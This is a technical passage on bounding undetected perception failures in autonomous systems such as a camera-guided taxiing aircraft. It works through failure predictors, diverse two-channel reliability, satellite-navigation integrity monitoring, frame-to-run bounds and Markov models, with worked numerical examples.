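Suppose the failure rate in glare ranges from 2 to 18 per cent around an average of 10, and the miss rate from 10 to 70 per cent around an average of 40. The covariance is then at most 0.08 × 0.30 = 0.024, and undetected failures occur in at most 6.4 per cent of runs in glare, compared with 4 per cent under independence.

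| What the engineers know | Calculation | Limit on undetected failures |
|---|---|---|
| Two overall rates | smaller of 1.09% and 5.8% | 1.09% |
| Highest miss rate of any type | 1.09% × 40% | 0.44% |
| Both rates in each condition | 0.002% + 0.400% | 0.40% |
| Both rates in each condition, and their ranges in glare | 0.09% + 0.64% | 0.73% |

The last row gives the predictor no credit in clear weather. Its limit is higher than the limits in the two rows above because those assume that glare is uniform. If glare is a mixture of mild and severe, only the first and last rows are valid limits. The sums in the last two rows use several estimates, so the engineers have to split the permitted chance of error among them.

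### A channel that may be perfect

Another way to avoid the covariance is to make a different kind of claim about the second component. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider safety systems with two channels, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. The British nuclear power station Sizewell B has such a system. One channel is a program of about 100,000 lines, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that it had no faults. It was required to fail on at most 1 demand in 1,000. The other channel is hard-wired and simple enough that one might argue it has no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect".

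Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that at least one demand exists on which it would fail. The derivation has three steps:

1. The system does not fail if A works or if B is perfect. It can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Nobody knows how often an imperfect B fails together with A, so assume the worst, that it always does. Then P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).
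3. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design, the same on every demand. If a demand defeats A, the demand was probably difficult, but that says nothing about whether B has a fault. Therefore P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B.

With two ordinary channels, the third step would need the covariance. It isn't needed here because the second step already uses the worst case for how the channels' failures are linked.

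The product is valid if p_A and p_B are known. In practice, assessors have to judge them, and their doubts about the two may be linked. If A fails in testing, for example, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a third parameter, C, the probability of a fault common to both channels, and assume that such a fault always defeats the system:

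P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B.

P_A and P_B are the assessors' probabilities when there is no common fault. With C at 10⁻⁵, P_A at 10⁻³ and P_B at 10⁻², the limit is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If both channels improved to 10⁻⁴, the product P_A × P_B would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the limit would still be just above 10⁻⁵ because of C. British guidance for civil nuclear systems recommends 10⁻⁵ as the lowest value to claim for common-cause faults.

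*Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) addresses the problem that doubts about the two claims may be linked. Littlewood and Rushby summarise one of its results as "multiply the claims and add the doubts", the rule given earlier for multiplying two confidence limits. With 95 per cent confidence that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent confidence that p_B is below 10⁻⁴, the doubts add up to 15 per cent, so the confidence in a joint limit of 10⁻⁸ is only 85 per cent.

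### Why a learned predictor does not qualify

Littlewood and Rushby extend the argument to an operating channel with a monitor that raises an alarm, which is the arrangement of a perception network and its failure predictor. The rate of undetected failures is at most

M₁ + F_A × P_B,

where F_A is the failure rate of the operating channel, P_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M₁ is the rate of failures from anything the two share, such as a sensor. Even a modest P_B of 10⁻³ would greatly reduce the risk.

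This reduction is not available for a learned predictor, because the predictor is certainly imperfect. It missed 10 of 200 failures in the campaign of 10,000 taxi runs, and a single miss is enough to set P_B to 1. The bound is then at least the network's own failure rate, as with the Fréchet inequalities. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, consider a "quasi-perfect" channel instead, but a predictor that misses one failure in 20 is far from that too.

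A learned predictor also lacks a specification to prove it against. Engineers could prove that the software raises an alarm whenever the score reaches the threshold, but not that the score reaches the threshold whenever perception fails. Littlewood and Rushby point out that "perfection" does not apply to this second relation because it may hold in one situation and not in the next, so its reliability has to be measured.

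A simple monitor can have the same problem. In 1997, a monitor on an American Airlines Airbus A300 treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor had worked as specified, but its designers had chosen a poor sign of faulty data.

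For the taxiing aircraft, a small checker could compare the camera's cross-track position with a precise GPS receiver. Suppose the contract allows an error of 0.5 metres and the checker raises an alarm when the two positions differ by more than 0.25 metres. If GPS is within 0.25 metres of the truth, every perception failure in position causes an alarm. An undetected failure therefore needs either a larger GPS error or a fault in the checker:

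P(failed and silent) ≤ P(GPS error of 0.25 m or more) + P(failed) × P(checker imperfect).

If GPS is that far out in 1 run in 1,000 and the checker has a 1 per cent chance of being imperfect, the limit is 0.001 + 0.0109 × 0.01, or 0.11 per cent, which is within the budget of 0.2 per cent. The first term is a Fréchet limit, so it holds even if GPS and camera tend to fail together. The Fréchet limit is useful here because large GPS errors are rare, whereas a learned predictor often raises no alarm. The checker produces more false alarms, since a camera error of 0.3 metres is within the contract but would trigger one. It also does not detect errors in heading.

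### Integrity risk in satellite navigation

Aircraft that navigate by satellite already use a limit on a joint probability of error and silence. Joerger, Stevanovic and colleagues (2016), in *Integrity Risk Minimisation in RAIM Part 1*, define the integrity risk as

P(|ε| > ℓ and |q| < T),

where ε is the position error, ℓ is the alert limit beyond which an error is hazardous, q is a test statistic and T is the alarm threshold. RAIM stands for Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring. The receiver uses more satellites than it needs to calculate its position and checks whether their signals agree.

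Two measurements of the same position x are enough to show why the calculation is possible. Let them be x + v₁ and x + v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are independent Gaussian noise of equal variance. The best estimate of x is their average, whose error is (v₁ + v₂)/2. The test statistic is their difference, v₁ − v₂. The covariance of the two is

½ (Var v₁ − Var v₂) = 0,

and jointly Gaussian quantities with zero covariance are independent. The size of the disagreement therefore carries no information about the error in the average. Independence here follows from the noise model and does not have to be assumed separately.

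The same holds for many satellites. After scaling the measurements so that their noise is independent with unit variance, one can write them as z = Hx + v + f, where H relates them to the unknowns x, v is noise and f is a fault. The least-squares error is (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ(v + f). The test uses p = Q(v + f), where the matrix Q satisfies QH = 0 and so removes everything that a change in position could explain. The covariance between the error and p is

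(HᵀH)⁻¹HᵀQᵀ = (HᵀH)⁻¹(QH)ᵀ = 0.

Joerger and colleagues credit the proof for any test based on p to Joerger, Chan and Pervan (2014), in *Solution separation versus residual-based RAIM*.

### What a fault does to the calculation

The independence holds for a given fault. A fault of f metres in one of the two measurements moves the average by f/2 and the difference by f, so it makes both a large error and an alarm more likely. Suppose each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the alert limit is 0.5 metres, and the threshold is 0.47 metres, which gives one false alarm in 1,000 pairs of readings:

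| Fault in one measurement | P(error above 0.5 m) | P(no alarm) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 m | 0.02% | 40% | 0.008% |
| 0.73 m | 2.8% | 3.1% | 0.086% |
| 1.00 m | 50% | 0.008% | 0.004% |

A small fault often goes undetected but rarely causes a hazardous error, while a large one is usually detected. The risk is highest for a fault of about 0.73 metres, which has a 0.00086 probability of causing a hazardous error undetected. Nobody knows how fault sizes are distributed, so Joerger and colleagues assume this worst case. If a fault occurs in 1 reading in 100, the integrity risk from faults is at most 0.01 × 0.00086, or about 9 in a million.

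This works only for faults that the measurements can reveal. If both measurements are wrong by the same amount, their difference does not change, so the fault goes undetected and the average is wrong by that amount. RAIM therefore requires a list of possible faults with a probability for each. Joerger and colleagues' version covers faults in one satellite at a time. It assumes that satellites fail rarely and independently, and counts the probability of two or more simultaneous faults against the budget.

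Some faults affect many satellites at once. *New Advanced RAIM Improved Availability* discusses errors in the parameters that describe the Earth's orientation, which can cause faults across a whole constellation. The paper's remedy is to use two independent constellations.

### From satellites to runway corners

In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), Valentin, Katz and colleagues at Stanford and Airbus applied the method to cameras. They trained a network to find the four corners of a runway in an image and to give a standard deviation for each coordinate. Since the runway's true dimensions are known, a solver can find the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the corners. The four corners provide eight coordinates for six unknowns. The test measures how far the network's corners lie from where the best solution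 would put them, relative to the predicted uncertainty.

On 1,261 validation images, the test statistic closely followed the distribution that the Gaussian model predicts. Valentin and colleagues then simulated a mistake the network sometimes makes, in which it places the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The resulting values of the statistic were clearly separate from those of normal images, so the test could detect this mistake reliably.

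Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) add the second half of the satellite method in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*. A protection level is a limit on the position error that holds with a stated probability even if a fault has gone undetected. The aircraft may rely on the camera only while the protection level is below the alert limit. To calculate the protection level, they take the worst listed fault that the test might still miss, work out how far it would move the estimate, and add a margin for noise.

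For the two measurements above, with a permitted risk of 1 in 100,000, this fault is 0.93 metres. It moves the average by 0.47 metres, and adding the noise margin of 0.32 metres gives a protection level of 0.79 metres. With an alert limit of 0.5 metres, the system would have to declare itself unavailable even though its actual risk is within the permitted level. The formula is conservative because it adds a worst-case fault to worst-case noise.

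The protection levels are large with four corners. In a simulation by Bruvik and colleagues, the level along the approach path was over 700 metres when the aircraft was 2 kilometres from the runway. It fell below 140 metres when another instrument supplied the aircraft's orientation. At 1 kilometre, increasing the number of detected points from 4 to 30 reduced the level from over 400 metres to below 26 metres.

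The satellite method rests on assumptions that are harder to defend for a learned detector:

- **Gaussian errors.** The predicted uncertainties matched the errors well on the validation images, though Valentin and colleagues suggest enlarging them by about 20 per cent. But Bruvik and colleagues work with a risk of 1 in 100,000, and 1,261 images without an extreme error could support a limit of only about 1 in 400. Valentin and colleagues also warn that the network may be confident and badly wrong on images unlike its training data.
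- **Independent noise.** All the corners come from one network and one image, so blur or a tilted camera may shift them together. Valentin and colleagues state that the test weakens as the pixel errors become more correlated, and that it cannot detect a fault if they are perfectly correlated. Adding more points from the same image does not average out an error that they share.
- **Known fault probabilities.** Operators have years of monitoring data on satellite faults. For the corner detector, Bruvik and colleagues assume that each point is wrong with probability 1 in 10,000, independently of the others, and leave it to future work to estimate this figure from data.

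The assumption of independent faults matters most with four corners, because the test can then handle only one wrong corner. If faults are independent, two or more corners are wrong in about 6 images in 100 million, which is negligible. But at least one corner is wrong in about 4 images in 10,000. If one in 40 of those images had a second wrong corner, double faults alone would reach the permitted risk of 1 in 100,000.

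Double faults are likely, since the network tends to misplace an edge rather than a single point. The 184-metre mistake is a double fault, because the far end of the runway has two corners. The test caught it, but the protection level for four corners does not cover it. Monitoring double faults requires at least five points, and the probabilities would still have to reflect that neighbouring points fail together.

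Valentin and colleagues also mistakenly prefer slightly overestimated uncertainties as a way to keep the test sensitive to faults. Overestimates make the test less sensitive because, as they explain a few lines earlier, a larger predicted uncertainty makes the same discrepancy look less unusual. If the uncertainties are overestimated by 20 per cent, a discrepancy must be 20 per cent larger to cause an alarm.

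### Designing for less dependence

A second component is most useful in the conditions where the first fails. Suppose an alternative to the predictor in the glare example misses 20 per cent of failures in clear weather but only 5 per cent in glare. Averaged over the weather on the route, its miss rate is 18.5 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent for the original. Yet the alternative leaves undetected failures in only 0.07 per cent of runs, compared with 0.40 per cent for the original. Designers should therefore find out where the network fails before they choose a predictor.

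Nuclear plants apply this principle by basing their protection channels on different physical quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow. For the taxiing aircraft, GPS complements the camera well because it isn't affected by light or by rain on the lens. Buildings can block or reflect GPS signals, but they don't stop the camera from working. Lidar is a weaker choice for a foggy airport because fog degrades both lidar and the camera.

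Separate sensors can still share data. If engineers label the training images with positions from the same GPS receiver that later checks the network, the network learns any constant GPS offset. The camera and GPS then agree on the same wrong position, so comparing them does not detect the offset. Labeling the images with positions from a ground survey avoids this shared error.

The alarm must also reach the fallback without depending on the component that has failed. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate computer monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of the main computers could no longer send commands to the pumps but still counted as the healthier of the two. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring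 how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have shown the problem much earlier.

### Measuring whether the design worked

Engineers should not assume that a new sensor fails independently of the existing ones. Suppose that in 10,000 runs the camera fails 200 times and GPS is out by 0.25 metres or more in 10 runs. If the two were independent, the probability of both failing in two or more of the same runs would be less than 2 per cent, so two overlaps would be strong evidence of a link. Finding no overlap would be much weaker evidence of independence. By the rule of three, GPS could still be out by that much in 1.5 per cent of the runs where the camera fails, which is 15 times its overall rate.

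Engineers can more easily show that one predictor is better than another, because they can test both on the same failures. Suppose the old predictor misses 10 of 200 failures and the new one misses 4, including 3 that the old one also missed. The two differ on 8 failures, and the new predictor catches 7 of those. If they were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the new predictor would occur only 3.5 per cent of the time.

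For a fair comparison, the engineers must first set both thresholds to give the same false alarm rate. They should then compare the miss rates in each condition. If the new predictor still misses a much larger share of failures in glare than in clear weather, it has the same weakness as the old one.

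## Carrying the bound from single frames to whole runs

Engineers usually test perception on single frames, but a failure rate that looks negligible per frame can be unacceptable over a journey. Salay and colleagues put an upper limit of 0.00000022 per frame on the probability that a car hits a stopped car ahead because its lidar-based detector missed it. At ten frames per second, that allows one crash in about 126 hours of driving. The limit is cautious because it assumes a stopped car at every intersection. The conversion is simple because a crash counts in only one frame, whereas the rate of undetected failures is harder to convert because each failure can last for many frames.

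### Adding up the frames

The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Applied to the n frames of a run, this union bound gives

P(undetected failure in the run) ≤ n × p,

where p is the average probability of an undetected failure per frame. The bound holds however the frames depend on each other. A taxi run of 100 seconds has 1,000 frames, so meeting the budget of 0.002 per run requires a p of at most 2 in a million. Even if frames were independent, showing this would take 1.5 million frames without an undetected failure. That is 1,500 runs, the same number as for a direct count of runs.

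The union bound is loose when failures last for many frames. In the invented campaign of 10,000 runs, 10 undetected failures lasted 50 frames each, which made 500 bad frames in 10 million. The bound on the share of runs with an undetected failure is then 1,000 × 0.00005, or 5 per cent, but the true share was 0.1 per cent. The bound is too high by a factor of 50, the average number of bad frames in the runs that have any.

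Engineers can remove this factor by counting only the frame in which an undetected failure first occurs. Conformal calibration with one score per run also avoids summing over frames. Sinha and colleagues' method and *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) both use this approach.

### Misses that persist

Assuming that frames are independent is much more dangerous than using the union bound, because it makes the system look too safe. Suppose the predictor catches 90 per cent of failures per frame and has five frames before the 0.5-second deadline. If the frames were independent, it would miss the failure in all five with a probability of 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

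Now suppose that 3 per cent of failures are of a kind that the predictor never flags, such as a runway marking that it also takes for the centreline. To catch 90 per cent overall, it must miss 7.2 per cent of frames in the other failures. The probability of five misses in a row is then

0.03 + 0.97 × 0.072⁵ = 0.030002,

which is 3,000 times as high. Better detection of the other failures would hardly change it.

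The two predictors have the same miss rate per frame, but engineers can tell them apart from consecutive frames. If misses were independent, the chance of missing the next frame would be 10 per cent, regardless of earlier misses. If the predictor never flags 3 per cent of failures, that chance is 35 per cent after one miss and 99.9 per cent after four. Engineers have to estimate the share of failures that the predictor never flags from whole failures. Showing that this share is at most 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 failures, none of them missed, and recording more frames of each failure doesn't reduce that number.

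### From missed frames to a hazardous sequence

Salay and colleagues calculate how many missed frames it takes to cause a crash when a car approaches a stopped car at 40 kilometres per hour. Like Salvi and colleagues, they set the thresholds at nine misses to lose track of the stopped car and five more before a crash. They therefore count an approach as hazardous if it contains at least 14 misses, consecutive or not, in up to 55 frames.

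If the detector misses each frame independently with probability p, the binomial distribution gives the probability of 14 or more misses. This probability is 0.0000115 per approach for uncrowded scenes, using an upper limit of 0.067 on p, and 0.00206 for crowded scenes, using a limit of 0.110. Weighting these two figures by upper limits on how common each kind of scene is gives a total of 0.0000998. Crowded scenes contribute 89 per cent of this total, although they make up at most 4.3 per cent of the mix.

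The calculation magnifies small errors in p. The exact limit for crowded scenes is 0.142 rather than 0.110, as shown earlier. With that value, the probability for a crowded approach rises from 0.00206 to 0.019, and the total rises more than eightfold.

Dependence between frames matters even more. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may miss an unusual car in every frame, and they propose a separate formula for such cars as future work. If 1 stopped car in 1,000 were like this, at least 1 approach in 1,000 would be hazardous, which is ten times their limit. The per-frame test would not reveal the problem, because these cars would contribute only 0.001 to the measured miss rate of 0.052.

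One can also calculate a limit that holds however misses depend on one another. In uncrowded scenes, an approach contains at most 55 × 0.067, or 3.7, misses on average, so at most 3.7/14, or 26 per cent, of approaches can contain 14 or more misses. If misses were independent, the same per-frame limit would reduce that share to about 1 in 100,000.

The case study has no failure predictor. Engineers could add one and then count only the frames in which the detector misses the car and the predictor raises no alarm. They would still need evidence about how long such misses last.

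### A Markov model of one run

A Markov model describes a run as a sequence of states in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. For the taxiing aircraft, each step lasts half a second, the deadline in the earlier claim, so a run has 200 steps. Most of the numbers come from the earlier budget: 20 perception failures and 82 false alarms per 1,000 runs, and a fallback that fails once in 50 activations. The miss rate is the 3 per cent just calculated.

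| From | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Failed and silent | f = 0.0001 |
| Sound | Fallback (false alarm) | a = 0.00041 |
| Failed and silent | Unsafe | m = 0.03 |
| Failed and silent | Fallback | 1 − m = 0.97 |
| Fallback | Unsafe | b = 0.02 |
| Fallback | Stopped safely | 1 − b = 0.98 |

In every other case, a sound aircraft stays sound. The model counts every missed deadline as unsafe, and the fallback keeps control until the run ends.

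Steps of one frame would have repeated the error about persistent misses, because a Markov model has no memory and each new frame would give the predictor a fresh 90 per cent chance of catching the failure. With half-second steps, m is the share of whole failures that the predictor has still not caught by the deadline.

To solve the model, start from the end. A failure becomes unsafe either directly or through the fallback, with a total probability of

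x = m + (1 − m)b = 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.02 = 0.0494.

A false alarm becomes unsafe with probability b. The aircraft leaves the sound state with probability f + a per step, so

P(unsafe) = (fx + ab)/(f + a) × [1 − (1 − f − a)²⁰⁰] = 0.0258 × 0.0970 = 0.0025.

The union bound over the 200 steps, 200 × (fx + ab), gives 0.0026. It is tight here because it counts each failure only once, when the failure begins.

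Halving one parameter at a time shows which matters most:

| Parameter halved | Unsafe runs per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 2.50 |
| Miss rate m | 2.22 |
| Failure rate f | 2.04 |
| False alarm rate a | 1.75 |
| Fallback failure probability b | 1.53 |

The fallback accounts for most of the unsafe runs because every alarm, true or false, leads to it. Undetected failures contribute as much as fallback failures only when the miss rate reaches about 10 per cent. If the engineers had set m to 1 in 100,000, the figure that assumes independent frames, the model would have given 1.94 unsafe runs per 1,000, and they would have concluded that undetected failures hardly matter.

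### Intervals instead of point values

The four parameters are estimates, so the engineers need to replace them with upper confidence limits. Suppose the 10,000 runs contained 200 failures and 820 false alarms, the predictor missed 6 of the 200 failures, and the fallback failed in 10 of 500 trials. For 95 per cent confidence overall, each of the four limits needs a confidence level of 98.75 per cent. The Clopper–Pearson upper limits are 0.0234 failures per run, 0.0884 false alarms per run, a miss rate of 0.070 and a fallback failure probability of 0.039.

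The union-bound version of the result increases with every parameter, so its worst case has all four at their upper limits:

0.0234 × (0.070 + 0.930 × 0.039) + 0.0884 × 0.039 = 0.0059.

This is more than twice the estimate and exceeds the 0.004 budgeted for undetected failures and fallback failures together. Replacing only the fallback's estimate with its limit would already give 0.0046, so the engineers should start by testing the fallback more often.

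Larger models need software for this step, because a parameter may raise the risk in one part of the model and lower it in another.

### The taxiing model with a runtime guard

Păsăreanu and colleagues built such a model from TaxiNet's test results. They divide the taxiway into five bands and the heading into three classes. They then replace the camera and network with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network reports each class for each true class. A simple controller turns left or right or goes straight. Their failure predictor, which they call a runtime guard, passes 82.1 per cent of images, and the system aborts after ten failed checks in a row.

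They solve the model with PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of reaching a given state. One can also work out the first few moves by hand from the published transition probabilities. Starting on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the aircraft has the following probabilities of failure within three moves:

| | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway | 0.91% | 0.40% |
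| Turns more than 35 degrees from the centreline | 1.7% | 0.76% |

The guard more than halves both probabilities, provided that perception errors in successive steps are independent given the aircraft's state. Nearly all the risk of leaving the taxiway comes from one sequence of wrong moves. Without the guard, the aircraft turns right when it should go straight (27 per cent), fails to correct this (20 per cent) and fails again (17 per cent). Multiplying these gives a probability of 0.91 per cent for the whole sequence. If a single cause, such as glare, produced all three errors, the probability could be as high as 17 per cent, that of the least likely error.

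The model makes the same assumption about repeated readings. It gives ten failed checks in a row a probability of 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. In fog, however, one failed check makes another more likely, because the next image shows the same fog. The aircraft would then abort far more often than the model predicts.

The guard's pass rate also varies with the aircraft's heading, though the model uses one value throughout. In the published counts, 95 per cent of images pass when the aircraft points left, 79 per cent when it points straight ahead and 81 per cent when it points right. Păsăreanu and colleagues mention that a separate rate for each state would be more precise. They also state that the analysis assumes independent, representative images and unchanging operating conditions.

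They used another program, FACT, to calculate confidence intervals for the results. Within two hours, it could not get beyond the short horizon in the table above. To get even that far, they removed every transition that never occurred in the data. For example, in 4,084 images where the aircraft was on the centreline, the network never placed it in one of the outermost bands. By the rule of three, this could still happen in up to 0.07 per cent of such images. The intervals with and without the removed transitions were nearly the same in the one case where they could compare them, but the probability of unseen errors shouldn't be set to zero in a claim about rare failures.

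### Separate matrices for different verdicts

Păsăreanu and colleagues use only the confusion matrix for images that pass the guard. In *DeepDECS*, Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues keep a separate matrix for each verdict and use them to design a controller that can respond differently to flagged and unflagged estimates. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (2024) presents the full method.

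A single matrix would hide how much TaxiNet's accuracy differs between images that passed the guard and images that the guard flagged. When the aircraft pointed right, the network reported the heading correctly on 63 per cent of the images that passed, but on only 9 of the 376 that were flagged. A controller with a matrix for each group can treat unflagged estimates as useful and flagged ones as nearly worthless.

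With n checks, there are 2ⁿ combinations of verdicts, and each needs its own matrix. Ten checks would need 1,024 matrices, and the 11,108 TaxiNet images would provide only about 11 for each on average, too few to estimate anything rare.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) separates the matrices by environmental condition instead. This helps when a cause of error lasts for a whole run. Suppose leaving the taxiway takes three errors in a row, and the network errs on 40 per cent of images in glare and never in clear weather. If half of all runs have glare throughout and the rest are clear, the probability of three errors in a row over three frames is 0.5 × 0.4³, or 3.2 per cent. A single averaged matrix would give 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent, because averaging treats glare as varying at random from frame to frame. Errors can still be dependent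 within a condition, for example when a patch of tyre marks misleads the network in every frame.

### How the controller affects the error rates

Error rates measured under one controller may not hold under another, because the controller determines the aircraft's path and therefore which images the camera takes. TaxiNet identifies the aircraft's band correctly in 84 per cent of images taken on the centreline, but in only 25 and 36 per cent of images from the two outermost bands. Păsăreanu and colleagues attribute the good results on the centreline to training data in which the aircraft mostly followed it.

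Suppose a precise controller keeps the aircraft on the centreline 90 per cent of the time and in the neighbouring bands the other 10 per cent. If we average the results for left and right, the network names the wrong band on 19 per cent of images. A gentler controller might keep the aircraft on the centreline 50 per cent of the time, in the neighbouring bands 40 per cent and at the edges 10 per cent. The same network would then have an error rate of 34 per cent. The predictor's miss rate can also change, because the mix of failures is different.

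When the controller changes, a confusion matrix for each position is easier to reuse than an overall rate, because the Markov model recalculates how often the aircraft visits each position. But the matrices remain valid only if the controller affects the images solely through the aircraft's position and heading. Driving faster may also blur the images, and braking hard may tilt the camera. Engineers who change the controller should therefore test the network and predictor in closed loop again, or at least compare images from the same positions under both controllers.

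### Checking the model in a new environment

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, add a test of whether the model still fits when the environment changes. Their method has three steps:

1. Build a Markov model from recorded runs, with an interval for each uncertain probability. With confidence 1 − α, the intervals contain the true values.
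2. Calculate the worst case over all values in the intervals. This gives an upper limit β on the probability of an unsafe run.
3. Collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that its true values also lie within the intervals. This probability is 1 − γ.

With probability 1 − γ, the new environment fits the model. If it does, a run is unsafe with probability at most β.

Suppose the model allows the network to misread its position on 1 to 3 per cent of images, and at a new airport it misreads 10 of 500. If the engineers start by treating every error rate as equally likely, the probability that the true rate lies between 1 and 3 per cent is about 87 per cent. So γ is about 0.13, even though the measured rate of 2 per cent is in the middle of the interval. To get a single figure for the new airport, the engineers have to add γ to β, and a β of 0.002 barely changes the total.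 Widening the interval would reduce γ but raise β.

The third step depends on a prior belief about the new environment, and the recorded runs must be independent. Peper and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic waypoint-following task and on a simulated car that must build momentum to climb a steep hill, where a network estimates the car's position from images. The check reliably distinguished familiar conditions from shifted ones. To apply the method to a system with a failure predictor, engineers would have to include the predictor's alarm in the outputs they model and validate.

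### A sensitivity study of road hazards

The fallback's large influence in the taxiing example has a parallel in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* by Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025). Their Markov model has eight driving states, defined by whether the car is at an intersection, whether it is fast or slow, and whether it is braking. They estimated the transitions from recordings of human drivers. Braking indicates a hazard, which the car may detect at once or overlook for a while. They calculated the probability of an accident over 9,100 hours, about a year of continuous driving.

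The probability of a serious accident was 0.001 when the perception system missed 1 hazard in 1,000 and the driving policy, the software that decides how to respond, made perfect decisions after a timely detection. It was 0.012 when perception was perfect and the driving policy had a failure rate of 10⁻⁵. The perception system's miss rate is a probability per hazard and the policy's failure rate is a rate over time, so comparing them doesn't directly show which component is better.

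In their final calculations, Popov and colleagues varied both components together. They changed the probability of overlooking a hazard from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, but the accident probability depended almost entirely on how often the driving policy failed after a timely detection. They gave the policy a separate failure rate after late detection, so they did not assume that the two components fail independently. In one case this separate rate was 1,000 times the ordinary one, but it hardly affected the result because late detections were so rare. The policy's failure rate also includes the safety monitors, so the study does not isolate a failure predictor's miss rate.

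Hazards that the car never detects could overturn this conclusion. The final calculations assume that the car eventually detects every hazard it first overlooks and that no accident can happen before then. For fast driving between intersections, the model gives an average detection delay of 0.8 seconds. Suppose instead that a car meets ten hazards an hour and overlooks 1 in 10,000, and that 3 per cent of those remain undetected and end in a collision. Over 9,100 hours, it would overlook about 9 hazards and have 0.27 collisions on average, far more than the driving policy causes in the model.

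Popov and colleagues also assume constant transition rates, and they had no data for some of the accident rates. They recommend the model for early design and for dividing the permitted risk among components. They expect a direct count to give a narrower interval for an accident rate than the same data fed through the model.

### Combining confidence from several monitors

A safety proof may rest on several assumptions, each with its own monitor. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, propose combining the monitors' confidence during operation to estimate whether the proof still applies. Their position paper reports no experiments.

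Ruchkin and colleagues use the example of an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. The proof assumes, among other things, that the vehicle responds to commands as modelled and that its error in locating the pipeline stays within a limit. Some assumptions matter only at certain times. For example, once the vehicle has detected an obstacle, the detector's tendency to miss obstacles no longer matters for that one. The researchers write these conditions as a logical formula so that an irrelevant assumption does not lower the overall confidence.

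The published formula swaps two of the assumptions, although the accompanying explanation states them correctly. The formula checks for false detections when the vehicle has detected nothing and for missed obstacles when it has detected one. A monitor built from it would not check for a missed obstacle exactly when one could be ahead.

Ruchkin and colleagues say that assumptions about different components are often independent, while those about the same component are almost always correlated. For instance, a blurry sonar image can cause both a missed obstacle and a wrong distance estimate. They therefore plan to monitor each component's assumptions together and to model the remaining dependence between monitors.

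Dependence between assumptions matters little when the proof needs all of them to hold, but it matters a lot when a second component is supposed to make up for the first. Suppose two assumptions each hold with a probability of 99 per cent. If the proof needs both, the probability that both hold is 98.01 per cent under independence and between 98 and 99 per cent whatever the dependence. If either one is enough, the proof fails only when both are false. The probability of that is 0.01 per cent under independence, but it could be as high as 1 per cent.

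The safety argument must also convert confidence at one moment into confidence over the whole run. If a monitor gives 99.9 per cent confidence in each of 1,000 frames, the union bound allows a violation in every run. If violations last 50 frames on average, the bound falls to about 2 per cent of runs, but estimating that average again requires data on whole failures.
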